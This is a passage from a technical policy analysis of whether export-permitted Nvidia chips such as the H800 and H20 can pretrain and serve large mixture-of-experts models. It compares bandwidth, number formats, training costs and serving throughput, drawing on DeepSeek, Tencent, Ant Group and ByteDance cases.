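On these nominal figures, Nvidia's cut to the H800's link bandwidth makes it fail a test that the H100 passes. The H800 would pass if B were its two-way bandwidth of 400 GB/s rather than its one-way figure. In an eight-chip server, about an eighth of the tokens stay on their own chip, which raises the limit to about 7,000, but the H800 still fails. DeepSeek could use only 160 GB/s in practice, which raises the H800's ratio to about 12,400.

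The H20 passes even over the network because it computes slowly enough for a slow link to keep up. When the link is the bottleneck, each byte it carries can support 6,144 operations. Inside a server, the H800 could therefore run these layers at up to 1,229 TFLOPS, which is 62% of its peak speed and about four times the H20's speed. Over the network, the H100 and H800 would reach 307 TFLOPS and the H20 would reach its full 296, so all three would be about equally fast.

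For this type of model, the link limit in the 2022 export rule was therefore much milder than the arithmetic limit that replaced it. The slower links reduced the H800's speed in the expert layers by up to 38% inside a server, whereas the H20 lost 85% of its arithmetic speed in all layers. The H20's full-speed NVLink makes up for little of this loss because its bandwidth is already about nine times what the condition requires.

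The H20's margin over the network is only 4%, so small changes in the assumptions could reverse the result. A network card that delivered 45 GB/s instead of 50 would be too slow for the chip at peak arithmetic speed, but an H20 running at 85% of its peak would need only 41 GB/s. The result also depends on the model. Meng and Pan report that DeepSeek-V3.1's experts have an inner width of 2,048, which lowers the limit to 4,096. The H20 would then exceed the limit over the network, and even the H100 would slightly exceed it inside a server, before counting the tokens that stay on their own chip.

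Older chips are well within the limit inside a server. The A100 doesn't support FP8, so the token would also travel in a 16-bit format, which would lower the limit for V4-Pro to 4,608 FLOPs per byte. The A100's ratio of compute to interconnect bandwidth is only 312 TFLOPS ÷ 300 GB/s = 1,040 FLOPs per byte, and the V100's is 833.

The condition also assumes that the arithmetic units work at full speed. During small-batch decoding, they spend much of their time waiting for memory, which leaves the links more time for transfers. DeepSeek found that communication took less time than computation in V4's expert layers. Its software splits the experts into small groups and starts computing on each group as soon as its tokens arrive. On Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than software that ran the steps separately.

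DeepSeek advises chipmakers to balance arithmetic and bandwidth, since link bandwidth beyond a threshold brings little benefit. It adds that running arithmetic, memory and links at high load at the same time can push a chip to its power limit and slow it down.

### Number formats

The table shows which number formats the matrix-multiplication units of each Nvidia generation can use directly.

| Generation | Chips | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
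|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta (2017) | V100 | no | no | no |
| Ampere (2020) | A100 | yes | no | no |
| Hopper (2022) | H100, H800, H20, H200 | yes | yes | no |
| Blackwell (2024) | B200 | yes | yes | yes |

The V100's matrix units accept only FP16. BF16 also has 16 bits, but it uses more of them for range and fewer for precision, so it can represent values as large as 32-bit numbers can, while FP16's maximum is 65,504. Values in a model trained in BF16 may therefore overflow when a V100 runs it in FP16. The safe alternative is 32-bit arithmetic, but according to ALCF, the V100 runs that at 15.7 TFLOPS, about an eighth of its FP16 speed. On the A100, NVIDIA lists the same speed for BF16 and FP16.

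A chip can store numbers in a format that its arithmetic units don't support. For example, an A100 can keep weights in 4 bits, read them from memory in that form, and expand them to BF16 just before multiplying. This saves as much memory and bandwidth as native support would, but the chip doesn't get the faster arithmetic and spends some time on the conversion.

Support for smaller number formats widens the gap between generations for work limited by arithmetic. The H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100 when both use BF16, and 6.3 times as fast when the H100 uses FP8, which the A100 doesn't support, so it computes in 16 bits instead. The B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in BF16, and 4.5 times as fast when the B200 uses FP4 and the H100 uses FP8. The A100 can perform 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, according to NVIDIA's datasheet, but using them for an FP8 model means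 rounding its numbers again to a different set of values.

Native support doesn't guarantee the full speedup either. Narrow formats work better when each small block of numbers has its own scaling factor, but Hopper chips can't apply these factors to FP8 blocks in hardware. Benchmarks in *low precision training*, a set of technical notes, showed that FP8 training on H100s fell well short of doubling the speed of 16-bit training. The method DeepSeek used for V3 gained the least speed because software had to apply the scaling factors inside the multiplication loop, a step that Blackwell chips do in hardware.

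The lack of FP4 on Hopper has mattered less for DeepSeek's own models. V4 stores its expert weights in FP4 but multiplies them by FP8 values. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that current hardware has the same peak speed for FP4-by-FP8 multiplication as for FP8-by-FP8, though future chips could be a third more efficient at the former. An H800 or H20 therefore gets the main benefit of V4's FP4 weights, which is that they take up half the memory of FP8 weights.

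Storing weights in 4 bits helps most when decoding with small batches, where reading the weights takes most of the time. The example model with 14 billion weights shrinks from 28 GB to about 7 GB. An A100 could then read the weights in 3.4 milliseconds instead of 13.7 and generate about 290 tokens per second for a single user instead of 73. That is more than twice the speed of an H100 with BF16 weights. In practice the gain is slightly smaller because the scaling factors take up space. Nvidia's NVFP4 format, for example, stores one scaling factor for every 16 values, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per value, according to *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference*.

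With a quarter of the bytes, each byte supports four times as many operations, so the A100 becomes arithmetic-limited at a batch size of about 38 instead of 153. Its maximum output stays at about 11,100 tokens per second. The batch-size threshold falls from 295 to 74 on the H100 and from 37 to 9 on the H20.

Computing in FP8 doubles the H20's arithmetic speed and raises its maximum output to about 10,600 tokens per second, whether the weights are in FP8 or 4-bit form. The threshold for reaching that maximum is about 18 users with 4-bit weights, but returns to 37 with FP8 weights because the intensity and the ridge point have both doubled.

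Storing weights in fewer bits also helps a model fit on fewer chips. At 4.5 bits per value, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 39 GB, so it fits on one 80 GB A100, whereas the BF16 version needs at least two. The loss of accuracy can be small. In Nvidia's own tests of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528, converting the weights from FP8 to NVFP4 lowered accuracy by 1% or less on key language tasks.

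Software has to support the conversion too. NVIDIA's *Quantization* has a table of the formats that the company's inference software supports on different chips. Ampere chips can use 4-bit weights with 16-bit arithmetic. They can also store the KV cache in FP8, which halves the cache traffic even though Ampere can't compute in FP8. Hopper chips can combine 4-bit weights with 8-bit arithmetic. The table doesn't include Volta, so V100 owners have to rely on other software. None of these storage formats speeds up prefill or training on an A100, because arithmetic limits the speed of both and converting the numbers adds work.

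## Pretraining a large model

Pretraining repeats the same training step hundreds of thousands of times. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, so the run took at least about 350,000 steps.

### One training step

In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token. The chips compare these predictions with the real text to compute the loss, a measure of error. The forward pass takes two operations per active weight for each token, as in decoding.

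In the backward pass, the chips work from the last layer to the first and calculate a gradient for each weight, which is the amount the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. This takes about four operations per active weight: two to carry the error back to the previous layer and two to find the weight's own gradient. The chips then combine the gradients from all parts of the batch, and an algorithm called the optimizer uses the result to update the weights. Nearly all the arithmetic is in the two passes, which gives a simple estimate:

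Operations = 6 × active weights × tokens

The estimate is slightly low because it leaves out the operations attention uses to compare tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active weights, it gives 222 billion operations per token, while Zhao and colleagues put the true figure at about 250 billion for texts of 4,096 tokens.

They also timed V3's training steps on 2,048 H800s, which took 19.9 seconds each. The forward and backward passes took 17.6 seconds, mostly with the two interleaved, and the optimizer took 0.3 seconds. For the other 2.1 seconds, about a tenth of the step, chips were idle, waiting for work from other chips.

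### What has to fit in memory

Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. With Adam, a common optimizer, developers typically store each weight and its gradient in 16 bits, plus a 32-bit copy of the weight and two 32-bit running averages of past gradients. That adds up to 16 bytes per weight, compared with two for running the model in BF16. DeepSeek trained most of V4 with a different optimizer, Muon, which keeps only one running average and so needs about 12 bytes per weight.

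At 12 bytes per weight, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights take up about 19 TB. All of them must be held in memory, although each token uses only 3%. They would fill the memory of 240 H100s, 200 H20s or 1,200 of the 16 GB V100s. A large developer could get any of these, so memory size alone doesn't prevent pretraining on older chips.

The chips must also store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass reuses. Their size depends on how many tokens a chip is processing. Developers can save memory by discarding some activations and recomputing them later, as DeepSeek does in V4 for those that take little computation to reproduce. An H20 has more memory than an H100 but much less computing power, so it benefits more from keeping activations.

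### Four ways to divide the work

Developers usually combine several of these methods:

| Method | What the chips divide | What they send each other | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | the batch | gradients and updated weights | once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | each weight matrix | partial results for every token | several times per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | the layers | each token's values, and later its gradients | at each boundary between groups of layers |
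| Expert parallelism | the experts | tokens and the experts' results | twice per expert layer in each pass |

Data parallelism puts a copy of the model on each group of chips and gives each group a different part of the batch. Suppose 320 H100s hold one copy of V4-Pro, so that each chip holds 5 billion weights. In BF16, each chip sends 10 GB of gradients and later 10 GB of updated weights, which takes about 0.4 seconds in total over a 50 GB/s network link. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 7 seconds to process a full batch, so the exchange is a small part of the training step.

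Tensor parallelism needs much more bandwidth between chips. If DeepSeek had split every layer of V3 across the eight chips of a server, each chip would have had to send roughly 6 MB per token. At V3's actual training speed, that is about 75 GB/s, or nearly half the 160 GB/s that DeepSeek could get from the H800's NVLink. The same traffic would have used about a fifth of the H100's full NVLink bandwidth. These transfers are also difficult to overlap with computation, because the next calculation needs their results.

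Pipeline parallelism sends far less data, about 14 KB per token at each boundary in V3. But the chips holding the later layers must wait for the first tokens to reach them, so V3's chips were idle for part of each step. Expert parallelism depends on the balance between arithmetic and link speed described earlier.

### Slow and failed chips

No chip can start the next step until it has the updated weights, which depend on gradients from every part of the batch. If one chip out of 10,000 takes 10% longer than the rest, the other 9,999 wait for it and the step takes up to 10% longer.

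When a chip fails, the whole run restarts from its last saved copy. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure every 4.4 hours. Matching that cluster would take about 67,000 H20s, and one would fail every 39 minutes. A run on slower chips would therefore be interrupted more often, a drawback their datasheets don't show.

Zhao and colleagues also warn of silent errors, in which a chip returns a wrong number without reporting a fault. These errors can spread through a long run and damage the model before anyone notices.

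### How long a run takes on different chips

The formula gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10²⁴, operations for V4-Pro's pretraining. Dividing that by the cluster's speed gives the training time. Clusters never reach their peak speed, so engineers estimate the useful speed by multiplying the peak by model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the peak that goes into useful model computation.

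At 40% MFU in BF16, 10,000 H100s would take 28 days and 10,000 H20s would take 190. The table gives the time for other chips and what it would take to finish a run ten times larger in 90 days. The power figures use the ratings that Blablová and Rahman list and cover only the accelerators, not their servers or cooling.

| Chip | Days to train V4-Pro on 10,000 chips | Chips for a tenfold run in 90 days | Power of those chips, MW |
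|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 225 | 249,500 | 75 |
| A100 | 90 | 100,000 | 40 |
| H100 | 28 | 31,500 | 22 |
| H20 | 190 | 211,000 | – |
| B200 | 12 | 13,900 | 14 |

An MFU of 40% is somewhat optimistic for the H100. Zhao and colleagues report 43.7% for V3, but that figure counts attention operations that the model doesn't need. Under the six-operations formula, V3 trained at 342 TFLOPS per chip, or 35% of the BF16 peak, even though DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in the faster FP8 format. At that rate, 10,000 H800s would take 33 days to train V4-Pro.

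The H20 might exceed 40% of its peak, since memory and link speeds limit a slow chip less. But even at 100%, it would take 76 days, 2.7 times as long as the H100 at 40%. If both the H800 and the H20 reached 40%, the V4-Pro run would cost about $36 million on H800s and $84 million on H20s at the rental prices that Yan and colleagues used.

### A run ten times larger

The tenfold run would need 211,000 H20s, a large share of any country's supply. IFP's *The H20 Problem*, from April 2025, put China's stock at roughly a million, with another 1.3 million on order for more than $16 billion. At that price, the run's chips would cost about $2.6 billion. To use less power than the 31,500 H100s, each H20 would have to draw less than 105 W, and even the V100 is rated at 300 W.

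US rules also forbid exporting H20s for use in a Chinese "supercomputer", and IFP estimates that a data center would reach that threshold at about 2,700 H20s. Training V4-Pro on that many would take almost two years.

Links become a bigger problem if the developer wants to finish training quickly. Suppose a model had 3.2 times V4-Pro's weights and was trained on 3.2 times as many tokens. On 100,000 H100s the run would take 28 days, but each step would last only 2.2 seconds if the batch stayed the same size. The 0.4-second gradient exchange would equal almost a fifth of the step. A larger batch would help, but beyond some point extra tokens in a batch improve the model less. Using many slow chips has a similar drawback, because each chip gets a smaller share of the batch and the pipeline is harder to keep full.

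The leading American labs rarely publish the size of their training runs, so any comparison with the largest runs of 2026 must start from cluster sizes. Blablová and Rahman wrote in mid-2025 that frontier training used hundreds of thousands of chips. A cluster of 200,000 H100s could do about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% MFU, or 63 times as many as V4-Pro's pretraining used. The largest runs of 2026 may well be bigger, since developers now have faster chips.

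### DeepSeek-V3 on H800s

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented case of a strong model trained on export-permitted chips. In testimony to a House committee, Allen cited DeepSeek's figure of 2,788,000 GPU-hours to train the model, or 57 days on 2,048 chips. At the measured speed of 273 billion tokens a day, that was enough time to process about 15 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek designed the model and its software around the H800's slow NVLink:

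- It avoided tensor parallelism in training and relied on pipeline and expert parallelism. Its pipeline software, DualPipe, sends tokens to experts while the chips compute on other tokens.
- It gave each server eight 400 Gbit/s network cards, one for each GPU, to make up for some of the lost bandwidth inside the server.
- It limited where tokens could go. V3 sends each token to eight of 256 experts, spread over eight servers, but DeepSeek allowed no token to use experts on more than four servers. A token crosses the network once per server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips.
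- It trained in FP8, which halves the traffic when tokens travel to their experts. In tests on two smaller models, the loss of accuracy compared with BF16 was below 0.25%.

Some of these measures used up computing power. DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of each H800's 132 processor blocks to moving data during training, which left about 15% fewer for the model's own arithmetic. An H100 cluster would also need some blocks for this, so the H800's slower NVLink probably accounts for only part of the 15%. DeepSeek hasn't published the same run on H100s, which would show how much. DeepSeek removed the limit of four servers per token in V4, so the limit evidently wasn't permanently necessary.

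The chip time cost $5.6 million at Allen's estimate of $2 per GPU-hour, or $14.7 million at the $5.28 that Yan and colleagues used. Neither figure includes the engineers' work or the smaller models DeepSeek first used to test its methods.

V3 shows that a developer can pretrain a competitive model on chips with slow links between them. It provides little evidence about chips with slow arithmetic, because the H800 module had the full arithmetic speed of the H100, the leading chip of its time. The 57-day run would have taken more than a year on the same number of H20s at the same efficiency, and about five months on 2,048 A100s at 40% MFU.

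Export law did limit the scale of DeepSeek's training. The company's network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third as many as V4-Pro and around 0.5% of what the hypothetical 200,000-chip cluster could do in 90 days.

### Did Tencent pretrain Hunyuan-Large on H20s?

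V3 leaves open whether a developer can pretrain on chips with weak arithmetic, and Hunyuan-Large might seem to answer that question. Tencent released this mixture-of-experts model in November 2024, with 389 billion weights, 52 billion of them active. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argued that Tencent had trained it on H20s and that export limits based on hardware were therefore futile. Its main evidence was the README file that Tencent published with the code. According to the paper, that file explicitly named the H20 as the training chip.

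A copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, mentions the H20 in instructions for other developers. They can fine-tune the whole model on at least 32 H20s, or adjust a small set of added weights on eight. Running it in BF16 takes 16 H800s or H20s. These instructions don't cover the original pretraining, and the model card, Tencent's *Hunyuan Large*, doesn't name any training hardware.

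Gupta and colleagues also looked for clues in the code. Its communication library works only with Nvidia chips, its use of BF16 rules out chips older than the A100's generation, and its network settings point to data center GPUs. But they acknowledge that the code can't distinguish between the remaining candidates, which include the A100 and H100 as well as the H20. The scripts are for fine-tuning, so they may differ from the ones Tencent used for pretraining.

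IFP is more cautious and writes that Tencent "may have used" H20s. It calculates that the run would have taken at least four months on a cluster small enough to stay below the supercomputer threshold. That is plausible, because 2,700 H20s at 40% MFU could train a model with 52 billion active weights on about 5 trillion tokens in four months. IFP adds that V3 also took four months, but that duration doesn't fit DeepSeek's GPU-hours unless much of the cluster was idle.

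Tencent could have pretrained Hunyuan-Large on H20s, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it did. A run of that length would have been about a sixth the size of V4-Pro's.

The fine-tuning instructions show how a job can fit on a few chips and still run slowly. At 16 bytes per weight, full fine-tuning needs about 6.2 TB, twice the memory of 32 H20s, so Tencent's setup moves some of the data to the servers' ordinary memory. In the eight-chip version, one step took about 35 seconds and covered at most 16,384 tokens, which is fast enough for small adjustments but far too slow for pretraining.

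### Ant Group's mixed clusters

At Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, the best accelerators were scarce and also needed for serving users, while weaker chips were easier to get. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by Ant's Ling Team, describes how the company pretrained Ling-Plus on five kinds of accelerator. The model has 290 billion weights, 28.8 billion of them active, and Ant trained it on 9 trillion tokens.

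Ant identifies the chips only by letter but gives their specifications and hourly costs. The last column is the hourly cost divided by the number of operations a chip can do in an hour at peak speed.

| Device | Speed, TFLOPS | Memory, GB | FP8 | Cost per hour, RMB | RMB per 10¹⁸ operations at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 | no | 7 | 5.3 |
| B | 120 | 96 | no | 4.5 | 10.4 |
| C | 312 | 80 | no | 10 | 8.9 |
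| D | 989 | 80 | yes | 27.5 | 7.7 |
| E | 147 | 96 | yes | 5.64 | 10.7 |

Device D matches the H100 and H800, C matches the A100, and E is almost certainly the H20. Device A may be Huawei's Ascend 910B, which is rated at 376 TFLOPS.

Ant estimates that training on a trillion tokens cost 6.35 million RMB on device D and 5.08 million on weaker hardware, a saving of 20%. At those rates, the whole run would have cost between 46 and 57 million RMB. Ling-Plus performed about as well as other open models of similar size, so training on weaker chips evidently didn't ruin the model.

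The saving is less impressive than it looks. By the six-operations formula, the cost on device D implies a speed of about 208 TFLOPS, or 21% of its peak. DeepSeek got 342 TFLOPS from each H800. If Ant had matched that, a trillion tokens on device D would have cost about 3.9 million RMB, less than on the weaker chips. The comparison isn't exact, because the models differ and DeepSeek used FP8.

The H20 also compares poorly on price. At peak speed, only device A costs less per operation than device D, and device E costs 38% more than device D. Ant's saving is therefore weak evidence that export-permitted Nvidia chips are economical for pretraining.

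When Ant switched between chips, basic operations gave slightly different results, and over a long run these small errors could add up to large differences in the model. Ant had to check its software on each platform and move the data and saved copies of the model between clusters. It also built a storage system that cut the time to save a copy on 512 accelerators from 240 seconds to 90.

Training Ling-Plus took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, half as many as V3 and a sixth as many as V4-Pro. None of these cases comes close to frontier scale. Huawei's publicly disclosed Ascend training runs have also used only several thousand chips, according to Blablová and Rahman.

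### Training across distant sites

A developer without enough chips in one place might try to combine several data centers, but exchanging gradients between them is an obstacle. If two sites with 5,000 H100s each trained V4-Pro together, they would have to send each other 3.2 TB of BF16 gradients every 7-second step, which takes about 3.7 Tbit/s in each direction. With H20s instead, a step would last 47 seconds and the sites would need about 0.5 Tbit/s in each direction.

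The sites can reduce this further by exchanging less often, with each site updating its own copy of the model for many steps before they average their changes. With one exchange every 100 steps, the two H100 sites would need about 37 Gbit/s on average, less than one of DeepSeek's network cards carries. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less effective per token.

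Ant used a method of this kind, called EDiT, mainly to deal with slow chips. Groups of chips train separately and can synchronize after a fixed time instead of a fixed number of steps, so faster groups do more steps in between. This removes much of the waiting that a single slow chip causes in ordinary training. EDiT also gives less weight to groups with unusually large changes and ignores groups that look faulty.

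Ant's speed test of EDiT gives a 66.1% increase in speed, which would cut training time by 40%, not by up to 66.1% as Ant says. Even that increase is a projection for very large clusters under ideal conditions. Ant's clusters were in different places, but Ant describes moving the training job from one to another, which requires much less bandwidth than training on all of them at once. Ling-Plus is therefore evidence that a training run can survive changes of site and hardware, but not that distant sites can pretrain a large model together.

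## Serving a model to users

Operators judge a serving system by two delays. Time to first token (TTFT) is how long a user waits for an answer to begin, and depends mostly on prefill. Time per output token (TPOT) is the gap between tokens after that, and depends on decode. A TPOT of 50 milliseconds gives each user 20 tokens per second.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Arithmetic speed limits prefill and memory bandwidth usually limits decode, according to the roofline estimates given earlier. In a larger batch, each read of the weights serves more users, but the chip must still read each user's KV cache separately.

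Tschand, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention*, calculated the arithmetic intensity of three recent models at two batch sizes and two context lengths. Every part of decode fell below the ridge point of Nvidia's new Rubin GPU, which is 758 operations per byte in FP8, and only prefill exceeded it. The H20's FP8 ridge point is 74, so decode work that is limited by memory bandwidth on Rubin can be limited by compute on an H20.

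The KV cache grows with both context and users:

Cache size = users × tokens of context per user × bytes per token

*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), from the Chinese developer StepFun, puts the 8-bit cache for 8,192 tokens at 288 MB for DeepSeek-V3 (about 35 kB per token) and 789 MB for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B (about 96 kB per token).

The cache shares memory with the weights. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 GB in FP8. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, so it can't hold the model. Eight H20s have 768 GB, which leaves at most 97 GB for the cache. That is enough for about 337 users with 8,192 tokens of context each, but only 21 with 131,072 tokens each.

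Operators without enough memory can add chips or store each weight in fewer bits. The *DeepSeek R1* page in the documentation for SGLang, a widely used serving program, lists 32 A100s for the 16-bit model, 16 for an 8-bit integer version and eight for a 4-bit version.

### An upper limit on decode speed

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, fits on either server. It has 284 billion weights, 13 billion of them active, and takes up about 156 GB, according to Helix's *SGLang vs DwarfStar vs vLLM+DSpark* (2026). With 256 users, the tokens in a batch together use more than 99% of the experts, so the server reads nearly all 156 GB at every step.

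Eight H20s have a combined memory bandwidth of 32 TB/s and can read the weights in 4.9 ms. Eight H100s have 26.8 TB/s and need 5.8 ms. Each token also takes about 26 billion operations, and the servers' FP8 peaks are 2,368 and 15,832 TFLOPS. The slower of the two processes sets the limit:

| Users | H20 server, tokens/s per user | H20 server, total tokens/s | H100 server, tokens/s per user | H100 server, total tokens/s |
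|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 205 | 52,500 | 172 | 44,000 |
| 1,024 | 89 | 91,100 | 172 | 175,900 |
| 4,096 | 22 | 91,100 | 149 | 608,900 |

The H20 server is up to 19% faster than the H100 server until about 440 users, when its arithmetic speed becomes the limit. The H100 server reaches that point at about 3,500 users. These figures leave out attention, the KV cache and communication between chips, so real servers are much slower.

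### Splitting the work between chips

Many operators run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. A prefill group processes the prompt and sends the resulting KV cache to a decode group, once per request. A 50 GB/s network link can carry the cache for an 8,192-token prompt to DeepSeek-V3 in about 6 ms. An operator with both H800s and H20s could therefore run prefill on the H800s and decode on the H20s with little added delay.

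Operators can also split decode itself between two kinds of chip. Each layer of a model has an attention part, which reads the KV cache, and a feed-forward part, which contains the experts. Only the feed-forward part gains arithmetic intensity as the batch grows, so operators can put attention on chips with cheap memory bandwidth and the experts on chips with cheap arithmetic. Tokens then have to cross the network twice in every layer.

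*MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind at ByteDance. The system gathers tokens from several attention groups so that each expert gets a large batch. It also divides the users into smaller batches that alternate between the two sets of chips, so one set works on the first batch while the other works on the second. Using two of these smaller batches instead of one raised throughput 1.9-fold, and adding a third raised it another 10–38% by keeping the chips busy during transfers.

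ByteDance tested a mixed cluster that ran attention on H20s and the experts on L40S chips, which are cheaper Nvidia GPUs with 362 TFLOPS. The models had 132 to 317 billion weights, and the latency target was a lenient 150 ms per token. For the same hardware cost, the mixed cluster generated up to 1.86 times as many tokens as H20s alone running Nvidia's serving software.

Only part of that gain comes from mixing chips. On a cluster of only A100-class chips, the same system beat Nvidia's software by 1.28 to 1.90 times, so splitting the layers helps even when all the chips are the same. The L40S has a TPP of about 5,800, above the 4,800 limit, so Chinese companies have needed a license for it since November 2023.

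Zhu and colleagues price the H800 at 5.28 times Nvidia's L20 and the H20 at 1.85 times. Yan and colleagues used the same two numbers as hourly rents in dollars. The price ratio between the H800 and H20 is unchanged, but dollar totals based on those rents, including the pretraining costs given earlier, may be wrong.

### The model matters as much as the chip

StepFun estimated the cost of decoding on different chips, assuming each always ran at full speed. It used hourly prices of $2.00 for the H800, $0.80 for the H20 and $0.75 for the A800, the export version of the A100. This table shows its combined attention and feed-forward costs per million tokens at 8,192 tokens of context. The last column uses the cheapest chip for each part.

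| Model | H800 | H20 | A800 | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $0.068 | $0.164 | $0.146 | $0.068 |
| Qwen3-235B | $0.143 | $0.075 | $0.110 | $0.062 |
| Step-3 | $0.063 | $0.080 | $0.076 | $0.055 |

The H20 is the cheapest single chip for Qwen3 and the most expensive for DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3's attention performs 32 operations per byte of cache, well below the H20's ridge point, where the limit on speed shifts from memory bandwidth to compute. V3's compressed attention performs about 512, which suits an H800 but not an H20 or A800. StepFun designed Step-3's attention to perform 128. These figures come from StepFun, which was promoting its own model, and they ignore network delays, but the difference between Qwen3 and V3 follows from their designs.

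### DeepSeek-R1 on H20 servers

Ant Group has published detailed measurements of a DeepSeek model on H20s. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Together with SGLang*, report that one server of eight 96 GB H20s read 16,500 input tokens per second, with prompts of 4,096 tokens. For decode, Ant joined two servers and offered three levels of service:

| Service level | TTFT target | TPOT target | Users per chip | Output tokens/s per chip |
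|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 s | 70 ms | 48 | 714 |
| Pro | 1.5 s | 50 ms | 32 | 675 |
| Max | 1 s | 30 ms | 12 | 423 |

These speeds are good enough for a commercial chatbot, but they don't make the H20 the cheaper chip for this model. StepFun reports 2,324 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek-V3 on Hopper chips, almost certainly H800s, with the same 50 ms target and a context of 4,096 tokens. That is 3.4 times Ant's figure for R1, which has the same architecture. The H800's output tokens would cost 27% less than the H20's at StepFun's prices and 17% less at ByteDance's.

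Ant's H20 servers also had less network bandwidth than DeepSeek's H800 servers. Each had four 400 Gbit/s network cards for eight chips, or 25 GB/s per chip, which is half of what the earlier link calculation assumed. At that bandwidth, an H20 running at full speed would have to wait for its expert traffic. *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models* (2026) reports that NVLink on the H20 provides about 360 GB/s each way, so Ant tried to keep the traffic inside the server. Spreading the experts over 16 chips kept about half of the traffic there, compared with a quarter for 32 chips. With 32 users per chip, the 16-chip group generated 675 tokens per second per chip and the 32-chip group generated 585.

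Newer chips are further ahead. LMSYS, a research organization that supports SGLang, published two sets of results in 2025. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* gives results for H100s, and *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* gives them for the GB200 NVL72, a Blackwell system that links 72 GPUs by NVLink.

| Chip | Prompt length | Input tokens/s per chip | Output tokens/s per chip |
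|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 4,096 | 2,063 | 714 |
| H100 | 2,000 | 6,538 | 2,788 |
| GB200 | 2,000 | 26,156 | 13,386 |

The longer prompts put the H20 at a disadvantage. Even so, the H100 was only 3.2 times as fast at prefill, although its peak arithmetic speed is 6.7 times as high. At two operations per active weight, the H20 reached about 52% of its FP8 peak and the H100 24%. The H20's low ridge point would suggest this higher utilization. The GB200 generated 19 times as many output tokens per chip as the H20, partly because it used FP4 weights.

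### A100s and V100s

Older chips look best when the buyer counts only the purchase price. Cao and colleagues measured peak throughput against purchase price on the 70-billion-weight Llama model and found 0.19 tokens per second per dollar for A100s, 0.13 for H100s and 0.06 for B200s. At second-hand prices, eight A100s cost 31% as much as the H100s and ran at about 46% of their speed, or about 8,800 tokens per second. The comparison with the B200 is less fair, because its price covers a whole new server.

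The oldest chips can use enough electricity to cancel out this advantage. On a grid with average emissions, second-hand systems produced about four times as much carbon per token as current hardware when running the small Llama model, and over 40 times as much when running the large one. The team also kept 10% more V100s than it needed, to cover failures.

Using more A100s than a model needs can waste money. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) tested Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model from 2023. Two A100s generated 2,347 tokens per second, and four generated 3,133 when they shared each layer, so the cost per million tokens rose from $0.87 to $1.30. Two copies of the model, each on two chips, would have produced about 4,700 tokens per second.

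### How DeepSeek-V4's compressed cache changes the balance

DeepSeek-V4 compresses the cache by merging the entries of neighboring tokens. In about half of V4-Pro's layers, it merges every four tokens into one entry, and a scoring step called the indexer picks 1,024 of these entries for each new token to use. In the other layers, it merges every 128 tokens and uses all the resulting entries. Every layer also keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed.

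*DeepSeek-V4* compares the model's cache with that of a common attention design, which would take up about 250 kB per token in a model with V4-Pro's 61 layers, or 250 GB for a million tokens. V4's cache is about 2% of that size, or 5 GB. The previous model, V3.2, would need about 50 GB, so a server can hold roughly ten times as many million-token conversations with V4 in the same memory.

V4-Pro reduces arithmetic less than it reduces the cache. At one million tokens, it needs 27% of V3.2's operations per token, so it does about 2.7 times as many operations as V3.2 for each byte of cache it stores. Its attention also does many operations per byte. To score each entry, the indexer compares 64 sets of 128 values, which takes 16,384 operations on 64 bytes, or 256 per byte. In the layers that merge 128 tokens, attention performs about 262,000 operations on each 576-byte entry, or 455 per byte.

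Both figures are above the H20's FP8 ridge point of 74 and below the H100's of 591. Arithmetic would therefore limit V4's long-context attention on an H20, while memory bandwidth would still limit it on an H100. The smaller cache makes serving easier on every chip, especially those with little memory, such as the A100. But it removes much of the value of the H20's extra bandwidth, because there is less data to read and more users fit in each batch.

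LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), which describes Ant's later work, shows how much easier long contexts became to serve. With four users per chip, each H20 generated 236 tokens per second at 4,000 tokens of context and 177 at one million, a drop of only a quarter for a context about 250 times longer.

Ant needed its own software to achieve this. It stored the expert weights in FP4, did the arithmetic in FP8 and shrank some of the cache's supporting data. Together, these changes raised the number of cached tokens per chip from 1.5 million to 5.7 million. The resulting system scored 95.5% on 1,000 school math problems, just above Ant's threshold of 95%. That test uses short questions, so it provides little evidence about accuracy on long documents.

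### Long inputs with short answers

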